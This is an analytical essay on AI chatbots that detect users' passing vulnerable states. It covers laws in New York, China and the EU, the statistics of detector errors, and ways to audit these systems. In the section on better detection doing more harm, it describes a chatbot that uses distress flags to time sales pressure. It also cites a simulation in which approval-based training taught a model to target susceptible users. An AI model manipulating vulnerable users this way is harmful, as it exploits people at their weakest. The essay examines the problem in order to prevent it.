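Suppose a 15-year-old writes on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. Monday's message makes Tuesday's question alarming. OpenAI says ChatGPT uses earlier signs of distress to interpret later requests, so that it can refuse harmful details or suggest something safer. Read literally, the New York law would forbid the chatbot to connect the two messages. It has no safety exception, although the attorney general can issue rules that might clarify the point.

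The law also leaves in place the older duty to detect suicidal thoughts. An operator can comply with both the law and that duty by responding to what a teenager writes in the current session. If she mentions wanting to die, asking whether she is safe is arguably a direct response, but asking how she feels when she only sounds flat and tired might break the law.

These limits have a good purpose, because a companion app that remembers a lonely teenager's worst moments and asks about them each evening can make her more dependent on it. But the limits also rule out a personal baseline of mood, which needs many earlier sessions. For minors in New York, a distress detector would therefore have to rely on patterns across people, and would make the errors that come with them.

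### What China kept from its draft

China came closest to requiring a general detector of emotional states. In December 2025 its internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would have required providers to be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions and dependence on the service.

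The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, shows how much changed.

| | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions and dependence | Promptly identify safety risks that users face |
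| Extreme emotion | Take necessary measures to intervene | Produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear danger of suicide or self-harm | Have a human take over the conversation, and reach a guardian or emergency contact | Intervene, for example by offering help, and notify a guardian or emergency contact |
| Serious financial loss | Offer comfort and professional help; for older users, notify an emergency contact | Intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact, whatever the user's age |
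| Training models on conversations | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |

The law firm William Fry noted that the draft required services to be capable of the human takeover, so a provider's best efforts would not have been enough. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) cites the scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The final text drops the takeover but keeps the call to a relative, which could be just as much of a shock.

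Even without the general duty to assess a user's state, providers still have to look for signs of it, because they must calm extreme emotions and remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to a machine. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users have to assess their own safety, including how they identify users in extreme situations, and report the results to the authorities. The measures set no accuracy standard for detecting these signs or situations.

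The fines are small for a large company. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they reach about $15,000 for serious violations and about $30,000 for violations that harm someone's life or health. An order to stop providing the service would hurt the company far more.

The measures exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. But a single product can both answer factual questions and offer comfort. While the rules were still a draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed classing a conversation as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a structured empathetic style. A chatbot that detected fear and answered more carefully would meet the first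 two. A company could therefore avoid regulation by not checking how its users felt, which is the opposite of what the rules are meant to achieve.

The measures also give extra protection to minors and older people. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the use of age as the only criterion for vulnerability and propose adding a person's mental condition. That would bring the law closer to covering passing states, but would also require providers to collect more intimate information.

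### European limits on exploiting a state

The European Union regulates what AI systems do with a user's weakness more than whether they detect it. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

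Exhaustion, fear and drunkenness are not on this list. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 extend the third category to some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt. They exclude loneliness because anybody can experience it, and the same reasoning would exclude a sleepless night. Heavy debt therefore gives a person this protection, but being awake at 3 a.m. does not.

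A separate ban in the same article can fill part of the gap. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and it isn't limited to specific vulnerable groups. But it requires significant harm, so a trick that cost a tired user £30 would probably fall outside the ban.

The Act separately regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data comes from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's guidelines count typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of a written text. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of "emotion".

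| What the system infers | From the words | From typing rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Fear or sadness | Not emotion recognition | Emotion recognition |
| Fatigue | Not emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition |

The law regulates typing rhythm more strictly than wording, even though wording reveals more about a person's feelings. Language models can often recognise distress in a message, while studies of typing rhythm have found only faint links with mood. One reason to regulate typing rhythm more strictly is that people choose their words but can't easily control how long they hold down a key.

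Emotion and fatigue may also be hard to separate. Excitement and sleepiness can both change how long people hold down keys, so a "fatigue detector" may partly measure fear. Its legal category would then depend largely on the purpose its developer gave it.

Where the definition applies, operators must tell people that the system is in use. The Act also bans inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines' interpretation, this ban would cover an employer's chatbot that estimated stress from typing rhythm, but not one that inferred it from the wording of an employee's messages.

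### Inferred states as health data

European data protection law covers what people write as well as how they type. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, in that case the name of a person's partner, which could reveal their sexual orientation.

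By this reasoning, a score for depression or suicide risk is health data even if the user never mentioned an illness. A single note that someone seemed tired on Tuesday probably isn't. But an operator that stores such notes may gradually build up a health record, because a hundred of them could reveal insomnia, and a record of drunken Saturday nights could reveal alcohol dependence.

The GDPR also lets operators process health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A frightened or tired adult usually can consent. An operator would therefore normally need explicit consent or a specific basis in law to keep mental-health scores on its European users.

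### Situational vulnerability in consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 gives special protection to groups who are vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Like the AI Act, it mostly lists lasting characteristics. Consumer Scotland's view that people move in and out of vulnerability fits the evidence on passing states much better.

Supporters of a situational definition of vulnerability argue that a company that can choose its moment can exploit customers who are only briefly vulnerable. Sceptics reply that everyone is tired, sad or distracted at times, so a seller couldn't know in advance which customers had special protection. A rule about the seller's conduct avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't require classifying customers.

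The directive already contains such a rule. In deciding whether a sales practice is aggressive, courts consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment, "of which the trader is aware". This can cover a recent death in the family or perhaps severe exhaustion. An accurate detector could provide evidence that the trader was aware, so a company that measures its customers' states takes on a legal risk that competitors who don't measure them avoid.

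### The savings question in China and the EU

Suppose the person at 3 a.m. asks about their savings in a companion app they chat with every evening. In China, the new measures cover the app, and its operator should already have the name of an emergency contact. Worry about a letter from the bank is probably not an extreme emotion, so the app can simply answer.

If the user adds that a man on the phone has told them to move everything to a "safe account", the user faces a serious financial loss, and the operator must offer help and promptly notify the emergency contact. A daughter who answers the alert might stop the fraud. But if the app has misunderstood and the user is the night-shift nurse, her family learns about her finances and loses sleep. If the emergency contact is the relative pressing her for money, the alert goes to the wrong person.

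If the app instead urges the frightened user to buy an investment before dawn, it risks breaking the measures' ban on psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. The ban isn't limited to listed vulnerable groups, so it protects an exhausted adult as fully as a child.

In the EU, the app can infer fear from the user's words without counting as an emotion recognition system. None of the European rules described above would require it to call anyone about the fraud. If the app made the sales pitch, the ban on exploiting listed vulnerabilities would probably not protect a user who was only tired. The ban on manipulative techniques could apply if the user stood to lose a large part of their savings. For a smaller loss, the user would have to rely on consumer law, and the app's record classing them as "frightened, awake 21 hours" would be useful evidence against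 the operator. Keeping that record could also breach the GDPR if it revealed something about the user's health.

### A duty to detect against a duty not to collect

New American chatbot bills both limit data collection and require certain high-risk conversations to be reported, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Supporters of a duty to detect can point out that the chatbot has to process the user's message anyway. If someone writes that they have taken an overdose, ignoring the message does not protect their privacy. Adam's Law bases its case for the duty on suicides and self-harm that people have linked to chatbots (California Senate). A duty also removes the advantage a service can gain by not looking for signs of distress.

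Opponents can reply that a score, unlike a message, can reach a parent, a court or a marketing department without the conversation that would explain it. At a large service, most flags for a rare crisis will be wrong. People who learn that their words can trigger a call home may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and those with the most to fear from their families would have the strongest reason to stop.

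These arguments support a duty limited to danger that users state fairly openly. Detectors perform best on such messages, the possible harm is grave, and the user has chosen to reveal the danger. The case for requiring companies to infer fatigue, drunkenness or hidden distress is much weaker, because the estimates are poor and often require a long personal history.

Deleting estimates at the end of a conversation would meet many of the privacy objections, but it would make detectors harder to check. To measure how often a detector misses a crisis or misreads a dialect, an operator needs conversations with reliable labels, including ones the detector didn't flag. The operator could ask users to volunteer their conversations, but people in crisis may be less likely to do so, and error rates measured on volunteers may not apply to them.

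## How do detection errors affect a guarantee against manipulation?

A guarantee that limits average manipulation across all users can still fail the vulnerable users it is meant to protect. Vulnerable users whom the detector misses get no protection, but they are usually too few to raise the average much.

### From sensitivity to a harm rate

A bank's chatbot might have two modes. In ordinary mode, it recommends products. When a detector flags the user as vulnerable, the chatbot switches to protective mode, in which it makes no offers and states the withdrawal penalty first. The operator promises that the chatbot will manipulate the user into a harmful financial decision in at most 1.5% of conversations.

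For vulnerable users, the harm rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two modes:

harm to vulnerable users = s × P + (1 − s) × O

Here s is the detector's sensitivity, P is vulnerable users' harm rate in protective mode, and O is their harm rate in ordinary mode. The rate for all users also covers people who are not vulnerable, including those whom the detector flags by mistake:

harm to all users = v × [s × P + (1 − s) × O] + (1 − v) × [(1 − f) × N + f × F]

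In this formula, v is the share of conversations with a vulnerable user and f is the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity). N and F are the other users' harm rates in ordinary and protective mode.

In an invented example, 5% of conversations involve a vulnerable user and the detector catches 80% of them. Vulnerable users come to harm in 10% of conversations in ordinary mode and 1% in protective mode. Other users come to harm in 1% of conversations in either mode.

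| | Conversations | Harm rate | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and flagged | 40,000 | 1% | 400 |
| Vulnerable and missed | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 1% | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.09% | 10,900 |

The overall rate of 1.09% is well within the limit, but 2.8% of the conversations with vulnerable users are harmful (1,400 of 50,000).

The overall rate of harm is a poor measure of how well the detector works. If the operator switched the detector off, one in ten conversations with vulnerable users would end in harm, but the overall rate would be 1.45% and the promise would still hold. An operator that wants to protect vulnerable users therefore has to promise a separate limit for them.

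False alarms cause no harm in this example because other users fare equally well in both modes. A protective mode that withheld useful information might be worse for them. If it raised their harm rate to 3% and the detector's false alarm rate were 30%, the overall rate would be 1.66%, above the limit. Some of that harm would come from missing information rather than manipulation, so a guarantee that covered only manipulation would exclude it.

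The harm rates are also easy to misjudge. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate the safety of financial and health advice from three leading chatbots. The model rated the advice about 5 out of 7 ("safe") when it had no information about the user, but rated the same advice about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it also received the profile of a highly vulnerable person. Those profiles mostly described lasting problems such as debt and isolation, and the study did not formally check the ratings against human experts. Still, an operator who measured harm without knowing users' circumstances could make a similar mistake and set O too low.

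### How many cases prove that a detector is good enough

To keep vulnerable users within the 1.5% limit, the detector needs a sensitivity of at least 94.4%:

10% − 9% × s ≤ 1.5%, so s ≥ 8.5 / 9 = 94.4%

Proving that a detector is sensitive enough requires testing it on verified cases of vulnerable users. If its true sensitivity were only 94.4%, the chance of catching n cases in a row would be 0.944^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 53. A detector that misses no cases therefore needs at least 53 to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 94.4%. With one miss it needs at least 84 cases, and with two, at least 112.

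*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the "rule of three", a shortcut that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has a particular problem, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n. The rule gives 54 cases here, almost the same answer.

A good detector can easily fail such a short test. With a true sensitivity of 97%, it would catch all 53 cases only about 20% of the time. A test that allowed some misses would need roughly 400 cases to give this detector an 80% chance of passing.

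Published tests show how far current crisis detectors are from this standard. *Copewell* (2026) reports that a wellness chatbot handled all 30 crisis scenarios correctly. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), one model found 12 of 18 high-risk calls from Arabic transcripts, and another found 16 from English translations. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) presents CoPoLLM, a support chatbot that chose crisis intervention for 80.7% of 938 high-risk samples. Nelson and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96.7% for the Verily filter on simulated messages about suicide.

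*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six researchers. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model used for the audit had flagged all six.

The table applies these sensitivities to the worked example, with 95% confidence intervals. The detectors identify crises rather than tiredness or drunkenness, so the table illustrates only the effect of sample size and sensitivity.

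| Detector | Sensitivity | Harm to vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Audit model for Ash, 6 of 6 | 100% (54–100%) | 1.0% (1.0–5.1%) |
| Helpline model, Arabic, 12 of 18 | 67% (41–87%) | 4.0% (2.2–6.3%) |
| Helpline model, English, 16 of 18 | 89% (65–99%) | 2.0% (1.1–4.1%) |
| Copewell, 30 of 30 | 100% (88–100%) | 1.0% (1.0–2.0%) |
| Verily filter, suicide | 96.7% (91.9–98.7%) | 1.3% (1.1–1.7%) |
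| CoPoLLM, 938 samples | 80.7% (78–83%) | 2.7% (2.5–3.0%) |

None of the detectors' intervals lies entirely within the 1.5% limit. Copewell's figures are also too favorable, because some of its 30 scenarios were exaggerations designed to provoke false alarms and so cannot test sensitivity.

The choice of denominator can make a system look much safer than it is for people at risk. Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash offered crisis resources in all six of the conversations the clinicians identified, so its failure rate is at most 0.5% by the rule of three. That calculation divides by all 600 conversations, including 594 in which there was no danger to miss. In a separate part of the audit, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Ash's safety classifier had missed. Ash offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The three failures are 0.015% of the 20,000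 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the audit model flagged, and 3.75% of the 80, which is the relevant rate for someone whom the classifier has missed.

If 1% of conversations involve a person at risk, as in the Ash sample, clinicians would have to read about 5,300 random conversations to find the 53 cases needed.

An operator could also be too cautious by combining the worst plausible value of every input. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds meant to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. They recommend using all the available information, which here could include results from earlier versions of the detector.

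### When better detection does more harm

So far, a flag has led to gentler treatment. Suppose instead that the operator uses flags to time its sales messages, and that this harms 20% of the vulnerable users who receive them. The harm rate for vulnerable users is then:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

The users whom the detector misses are now better off than the ones it catches. If M is vulnerable users' harm rate after a flag, the general formula is:

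harm to vulnerable users = O + s × (M − O)

Better detection reduces harm only if M is lower than O. Each extra percentage point of sensitivity lowers the harm rate by 0.09 points in the protective system but raises it by 0.10 points in the exploitative one, up to 20% for a perfect detector. The exploitative system's overall rate would be 1.85% if its sales messages harmed nobody else, so an auditor who looked only at the average would see a small breach of the limit and miss the harm in nearly one in five conversations with vulnerable users.

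A company might protect most flagged users while its marketing system exploits a few of them. Even with a perfect detector, exploiting more than 2.6% of flagged users would break the 1.5% limit for vulnerable users. If the company exploited 47% of flagged users, vulnerable users would on average be no better off than without a detector. This could happen without anyone planning it. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, ordinary training on users' approval taught a model to target susceptible users. The operator should therefore remeasure harm to flagged users whenever it retrains the model.

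### Errors that the formula hides

The labels used to test a detector may be wrong. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* found 74 instances, in more than 23,000 hospital visits, in which young patients denied a suicide attempt they had disclosed at an earlier visit. This method could not find patients who had never disclosed an attempt.

Suppose 1,000 users are vulnerable but clinicians recognise only 800 of them. If the detector catches 95% of those 800 and 40% of the other 200, its measured sensitivity is 95% but its true sensitivity is 84%. The operator would report a harm rate of 1.45% for vulnerable users, while the true rate would be 2.44%.

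Labels from language models can differ even more. In *aipsy-judge*, GPT-5 flagged about two-thirds as many items as Claude, so a detector that reproduced GPT-5's labels would have a sensitivity of at most 66% when measured against Claude's.

Mistaken labels can also make a good detector look worse than it is. If 5% of the "verified" cases were not really vulnerable, a flawless detector would leave them unflagged and so have only about a 7% chance of scoring 53 out of 53.

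The formula also assumes that people the detector misses would be harmed no more often than other unprotected vulnerable users. They may be harmed more often, because people sometimes hide the most serious part of their condition. A woman interviewed for *I just held it to myself* told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts but hid that she was about to act on them, because she feared the therapist would have her hospitalised.

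In the next example, the average sensitivity is still 80% and the average unprotected harm rate is still 10%, but the detector misses most of the worst-affected users.

| | Mildly affected | Severely affected | All vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vulnerable users | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Harm rate without protection | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Harm rate with the detector | 1.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |

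The real harm rate for vulnerable users is 4.8%, not 2.8%. An operator could discover this only by measuring sensitivity separately by severity.

The detector may also miss the same people repeatedly. Suppose each vulnerable user has ten conversations while in the state. If misses were independent, about 25% of these users would be harmed at least once. If the detector always missed the same fifth of users, the share harmed overall would fall to about 21%, but 65% of that fifth would be harmed. Even at the promised rate of 1.5% per conversation, 14% of vulnerable users would be harmed within ten conversations. A guarantee should therefore state whether its limit applies per conversation or per person. Repeated misses also weaken the 53-case test, because 53 conversations with five people are not 53 independent cases.

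A change in who uses the service can break the guarantee too. With 80% sensitivity, the overall harm rate exceeds 1.5% when more than 28% of conversations are with vulnerable users. The share might be that high between 3 and 5 a.m. even if it is only 5% over the whole day. Sensitivity may also change when the service opens in another country or starts accepting dictated messages.

### When people react to the detector

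Users may hide their state once they know the chatbot is looking for it, as people already do with professionals. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of psychotherapy clients in which 70% of those who concealed suicidal thoughts feared the practical consequences, mainly being hospitalised against their will. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were reduced. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% of the young people surveyed gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional. Uncertainty alone can make people hold back, as with a student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* who hesitated to be honest with a new counsellor because she did not know the state's reporting laws.

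People may be less guarded with chatbots. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), most participants reported taking no steps to protect their privacy during empathic conversations. A few used only text because they thought they might reveal more when speaking. But users could become more guarded if they learned that a remark about feeling hopeless might lead to a call to their parents.

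If a detector caught 95% of vulnerable users before the announcement, and a quarter of those it would have caught then began to hide their state, its sensitivity would fall to 71%. The harm rate among all vulnerable users would rise from 1.45% to 3.6%. An intrusive response gives people a stronger reason to hide their state, so it can cause the detector to miss more of them.

The chatbot's reply can also change the user's state before anyone measures it. Suppose 100 flagged users are all frightened and a kind reply calms 30 of them. If researchers ask how they feel only after the reply, those 30 correct flags will look like false alarms. A clumsy question about distress could instead upset a user who was flagged by mistake, which would make the false alarm look correct. Researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation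 in which making a prediction can change reality.

Such feedback places mathematical limits on guarantees. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, describe the strength of the feedback with a number L. If the operator changes the detector by a distance d, the distribution of the data changes by at most L × d. They ask what can be guaranteed once the operator has retrained the system until it and its users have settled into a stable pattern.

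If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid and informative answers in every such situation, however much data it has. The only answer that is always valid is "vulnerable or not vulnerable", which covers every possibility. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, it needs about 4 times as much data at L = 0.5, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9.

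These are worst-case results, so a particular service with strong feedback might still work well. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's model, L is larger when people can change their data easily. Typing "I'm fine" is easier than changing one's typing rhythm, so a detector that relies on what users say about themselves may face stronger feedback.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, offer a cautious way to introduce such a system. The operator begins with the safest threshold, which for a detector could mean putting everyone in protective mode. It collects data, then relaxes the threshold only as far as this sum allows:

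measured harm + margin for sampling error + margin for users' reactions ≤ limit

The method repeats this with new data after each change and stops when further changes would bring little benefit. Li and colleagues tested it on predictions of loan defaults. It works only if the operator uses knowledge of the problem to choose a large enough margin for users' reactions. Nobody yet knows how strongly chatbot users would react to a distress detector.

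### Carrying detector errors through to the whole system

Engineers who design self-driving cars and aircraft face a similar problem, because a camera's mistakes affect what the vehicle does next. One solution starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector assigns each label to each true state.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the example of a car approaching a pavement where there may be a pedestrian, an object or nothing. The method has four steps:

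1. Fix the true state, such as a pedestrian.
2. Take from the matrix the probability of each label the car might assign.
3. Work out what the car would do after each label, such as slow down by one unit.
4. Link the steps into a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one, and calculate the probability that the car obeys the rule.

In an example from Badithela and colleagues, a car recognises a pedestrian 10 times in 15, mistakes one for an object twice, and detects nothing three times. The car slows down if it detects either a pedestrian or an object. To stop in time from top speed, it must slow down at nine steps in a row and then recognise the pedestrian at the tenth. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) Cars that start more slowly do better because they have more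 chances to correct a mistake. They also found that making the detector more likely to report pedestrians caused more needless stops, so no single setting satisfied every rule.

The effect of detection errors also depends on the chatbot's design. Suppose a chatbot checks a vulnerable user's state after each of three messages, with a sensitivity of 80% each time. If it makes a sales offer when any check rates the user as alert, it will make an offer to 49% of vulnerable users. If it makes an offer only when all three checks rate the user as alert, the figure is 0.8%. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the detector made the same mistake about the same person every time, the figure would be 20% for both designs.

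Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. They replaced the camera and neural network with confusion matrices based on 11,108 images. They also added a check that rejected images the network was likely to misread. About 82% of the images passed, and the network's accuracy for the plane's heading was 76% on those, compared with 70% without the check. If several images in a row fail the check, the system stops or switches to a safe state. A chatbot could make no offers when its detector is unsure.

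Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent, representative samples and that conditions stay the same. Their confidence intervals also leave out mistakes that never occurred in their data. Zero mistakes in 2,101 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, and mistakes that rare would occur every day in a large chat service.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model of the detector for each environment, which for a chatbot could mean each language and time of day. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks the guarantee in the setting where the system will operate. Neither solves the problem of users who hide their state, because a taxiway does not change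 its appearance in response to being observed.

Conformal risk control is a different method, which chooses the detector's threshold from data so that its error rate stays below a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add one imaginary worst-case example to the real ones before calculating the error rate. For missed cases, the operator makes the detector readier to flag people until:

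(misses + 1) / (cases + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate

The permitted miss rate in the worked example is 5.6%, or 1 in 18, so the detector can qualify with no misses in 17 cases or two misses in 53. This is much easier than catching all 53, but the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure, while the earlier test gives 95% confidence about one particular detector. In a test on images of gut polyps with a limit of 10%, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

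The method has three main requirements. The test cases and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one population. The loss must have an upper bound, and it must never increase as the system becomes more cautious.

Missed cases meet the last requirement, because flagging more people can never increase the number of misses. Total harm may not meet it, because flagging more people also causes more false alarms. If the system exploits the people it flags, flagging more of them increases harm directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail almost completely when this requirement isn't met. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that a small change in the data has little effect on the result.

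The guarantee also weakens when the population changes, a problem that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) addresses. A result from Mahrous and Di Pietro shows that the miss rate can rise by at most 3 percentage points if the probability of any event differs by no more than 3 points between the new vulnerable users and those in the test. In the worked example, the miss rate could rise from 5.6% to 8.6%, and the harm rate for vulnerable users from 1.5% to about 1.8%.

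The method controls an average over all vulnerable users, so it could leave severely affected people unprotected. An operator could calibrate the detector separately for each group and use the most cautious threshold. That would require at least 17 verified cases from every group and cause more false alarms.

### Guarantees that do not depend on detection

An operator can avoid many of these problems by making a promise that holds even if the detector is useless. The table applies four such safeguards to the worked example.

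| Safeguard | What the promise depends on | Harm to vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Protective mode for everyone | Whether protective mode works | 1% |
| An inferred state may only reduce attempts at influence | Whether the rule also covers indirect signs of the state | At most 10% |
| Overnight delay | How many users recover by morning | 3.7% if 70% recover |
| Settings chosen in advance | How many vulnerable users have turned them on | 7.3% if 30% have |

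*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) argues that all consumers have some "ordinary vulnerability", which is a reason to apply safeguards to everyone. Doing so takes up the time of people who don't need help. Suppose that stating the withdrawal penalty takes ten seconds and provides the full benefit of protective mode. In a million conversations, this would take about 2,600 hours of those people's time and prevent 900 harmful conversations that the detector would have let through, or about three hours for each. That seems worthwhile, but questions can be more of a burden than statements. Participants in *Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing Suicide Risk Screening* often reported that repeated questions irritated young patients, and they doubted that all the answers were honest. Making no offers to anyone would also deprive alert customers of good ones.

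**A one-way rule.** The operator can require that a higher estimate of vulnerability never leads to more pressure. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, show how to build this kind of rule into a model. If x stands for everything else the system knows and z for the estimated vulnerability, the rule is:

pressure(x, higher z) ≤ pressure(x, lower z), for every x

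Such a rule doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network to predict who would pass the American bar exam, and it sometimes lowered its prediction when a student's grades rose. A model that could not do this was correct for 94.97% of students, compared with 94.89% for the neural network.

In the worked example, the one-way rule prevents the rise to 18%, because flagged users can't receive more pressure than they would without the detector. But it doesn't protect users the detector misses, so it can't bring the rate down to 1.5% by itself.

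The rule also has a loophole, because it compares users only when everything else is equal. A system could obey it and still put more pressure on everyone who writes at 3 a.m. Wang and Gupta prove that if no combination of other signals is more than three times as common among tired users as among rested ones, tired users can receive at most three times as much pressure on average as rested users. To close the loophole, the rule has to cover the hour, typing errors and other indirect signs. It must also exempt plain facts, or a tired user would hear less about the withdrawal penalty. The operator loses some sales, and falsely flagged users may miss offers they would have welcomed.

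If every large transfer has to wait until morning, the share of vulnerable users who recover overnight replaces sensitivity in the formula. A delay alone would meet the 1.5% limit only if at least 94.4% recovered. It works better with a detector. If the detector catches 80% of vulnerable users and 75% of those it misses recover by morning, only 5% remain unprotected and the overall harm rate among vulnerable users is 1.45%. This assumes that the people the detector misses are as likely to recover as anyone else. A delay also gives people more chances to notice a mistake. But it can do harm when an offer ends at midnight or a fraudster has the user's password, and it doesn't help people whose exhaustion or grief lasts for weeks.

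People can choose settings while they are well that determine what a chatbot does when they are not. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, suggests a similar arrangement for therapy, in which patient and clinician could agree before a crisis when hospital would be necessary. Such an agreement might also reduce concealment, because the patient would know what a disclosure leads to. A chatbot setting protects only people who turn it on, and those who need it may not expect to. Users also have to keep it up to date. If the operator turned it on by default, it would protect more people, but fewer would have chosen it.

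### Testing the same request with rested and tired signals

An outside auditor can check the one-way rule without knowing how the chatbot works. The auditor writes pairs of conversations with the same request but different signs of the user's state. In one, the user asks about savings in the early afternoon after a good night's sleep. In the other, the user asks the same question at 3 a.m., mentions not having slept and makes several typing errors. Raters who don't know which version they are reading then judge whether each reply pressures the user.

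Suppose the auditor tests 200 different requests.

| | Pressure in the tired version | No pressure in the tired version |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the rested version | 20 | 8 |
| No pressure in the rested version | 22 | 150 |

The chatbot pressured the tired user in 42 conversations and the rested user in 28. Only the 30 pairs in which the two replies differed can show whether the user's state mattered. The chatbot pressured only the tired user in 22 of these pairs and only the rested user in 8. If the user's state didn't matter, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1.6%. That is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot targets tired users. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which *Risk and Refusal* (2026) uses to compare how often models refuse to answer messages about suicidal thoughts under different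 conditions.

An auditor could partly follow Lee's experiment on distressed users. Lee sent all three user messages together so that every session had the same history. Replies to the same messages still varied somewhat because of how the providers run their systems, so the auditor should collect several replies to each version. The auditor should also use many different requests, because repeating a few requests hundreds of times would provide little evidence about replies to other requests.

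Testing each signal separately would show which one the chatbot responds to. The chatbot might ignore typing errors but push harder at night. If the auditor tests several signals on several chatbots, they also have to correct for the number of comparisons.

A chatbot that pressured both users in all 200 pairs would show no difference between them but should still fail, so the auditor should also report the rate of pressure in each version. The raters who compare the replies must not know the user's state, but someone who does know it should judge how harmful each reply would be. Kempermann and colleagues' ratings suggest that the same advice may be safe for a rested user but unsafe for a tired one.
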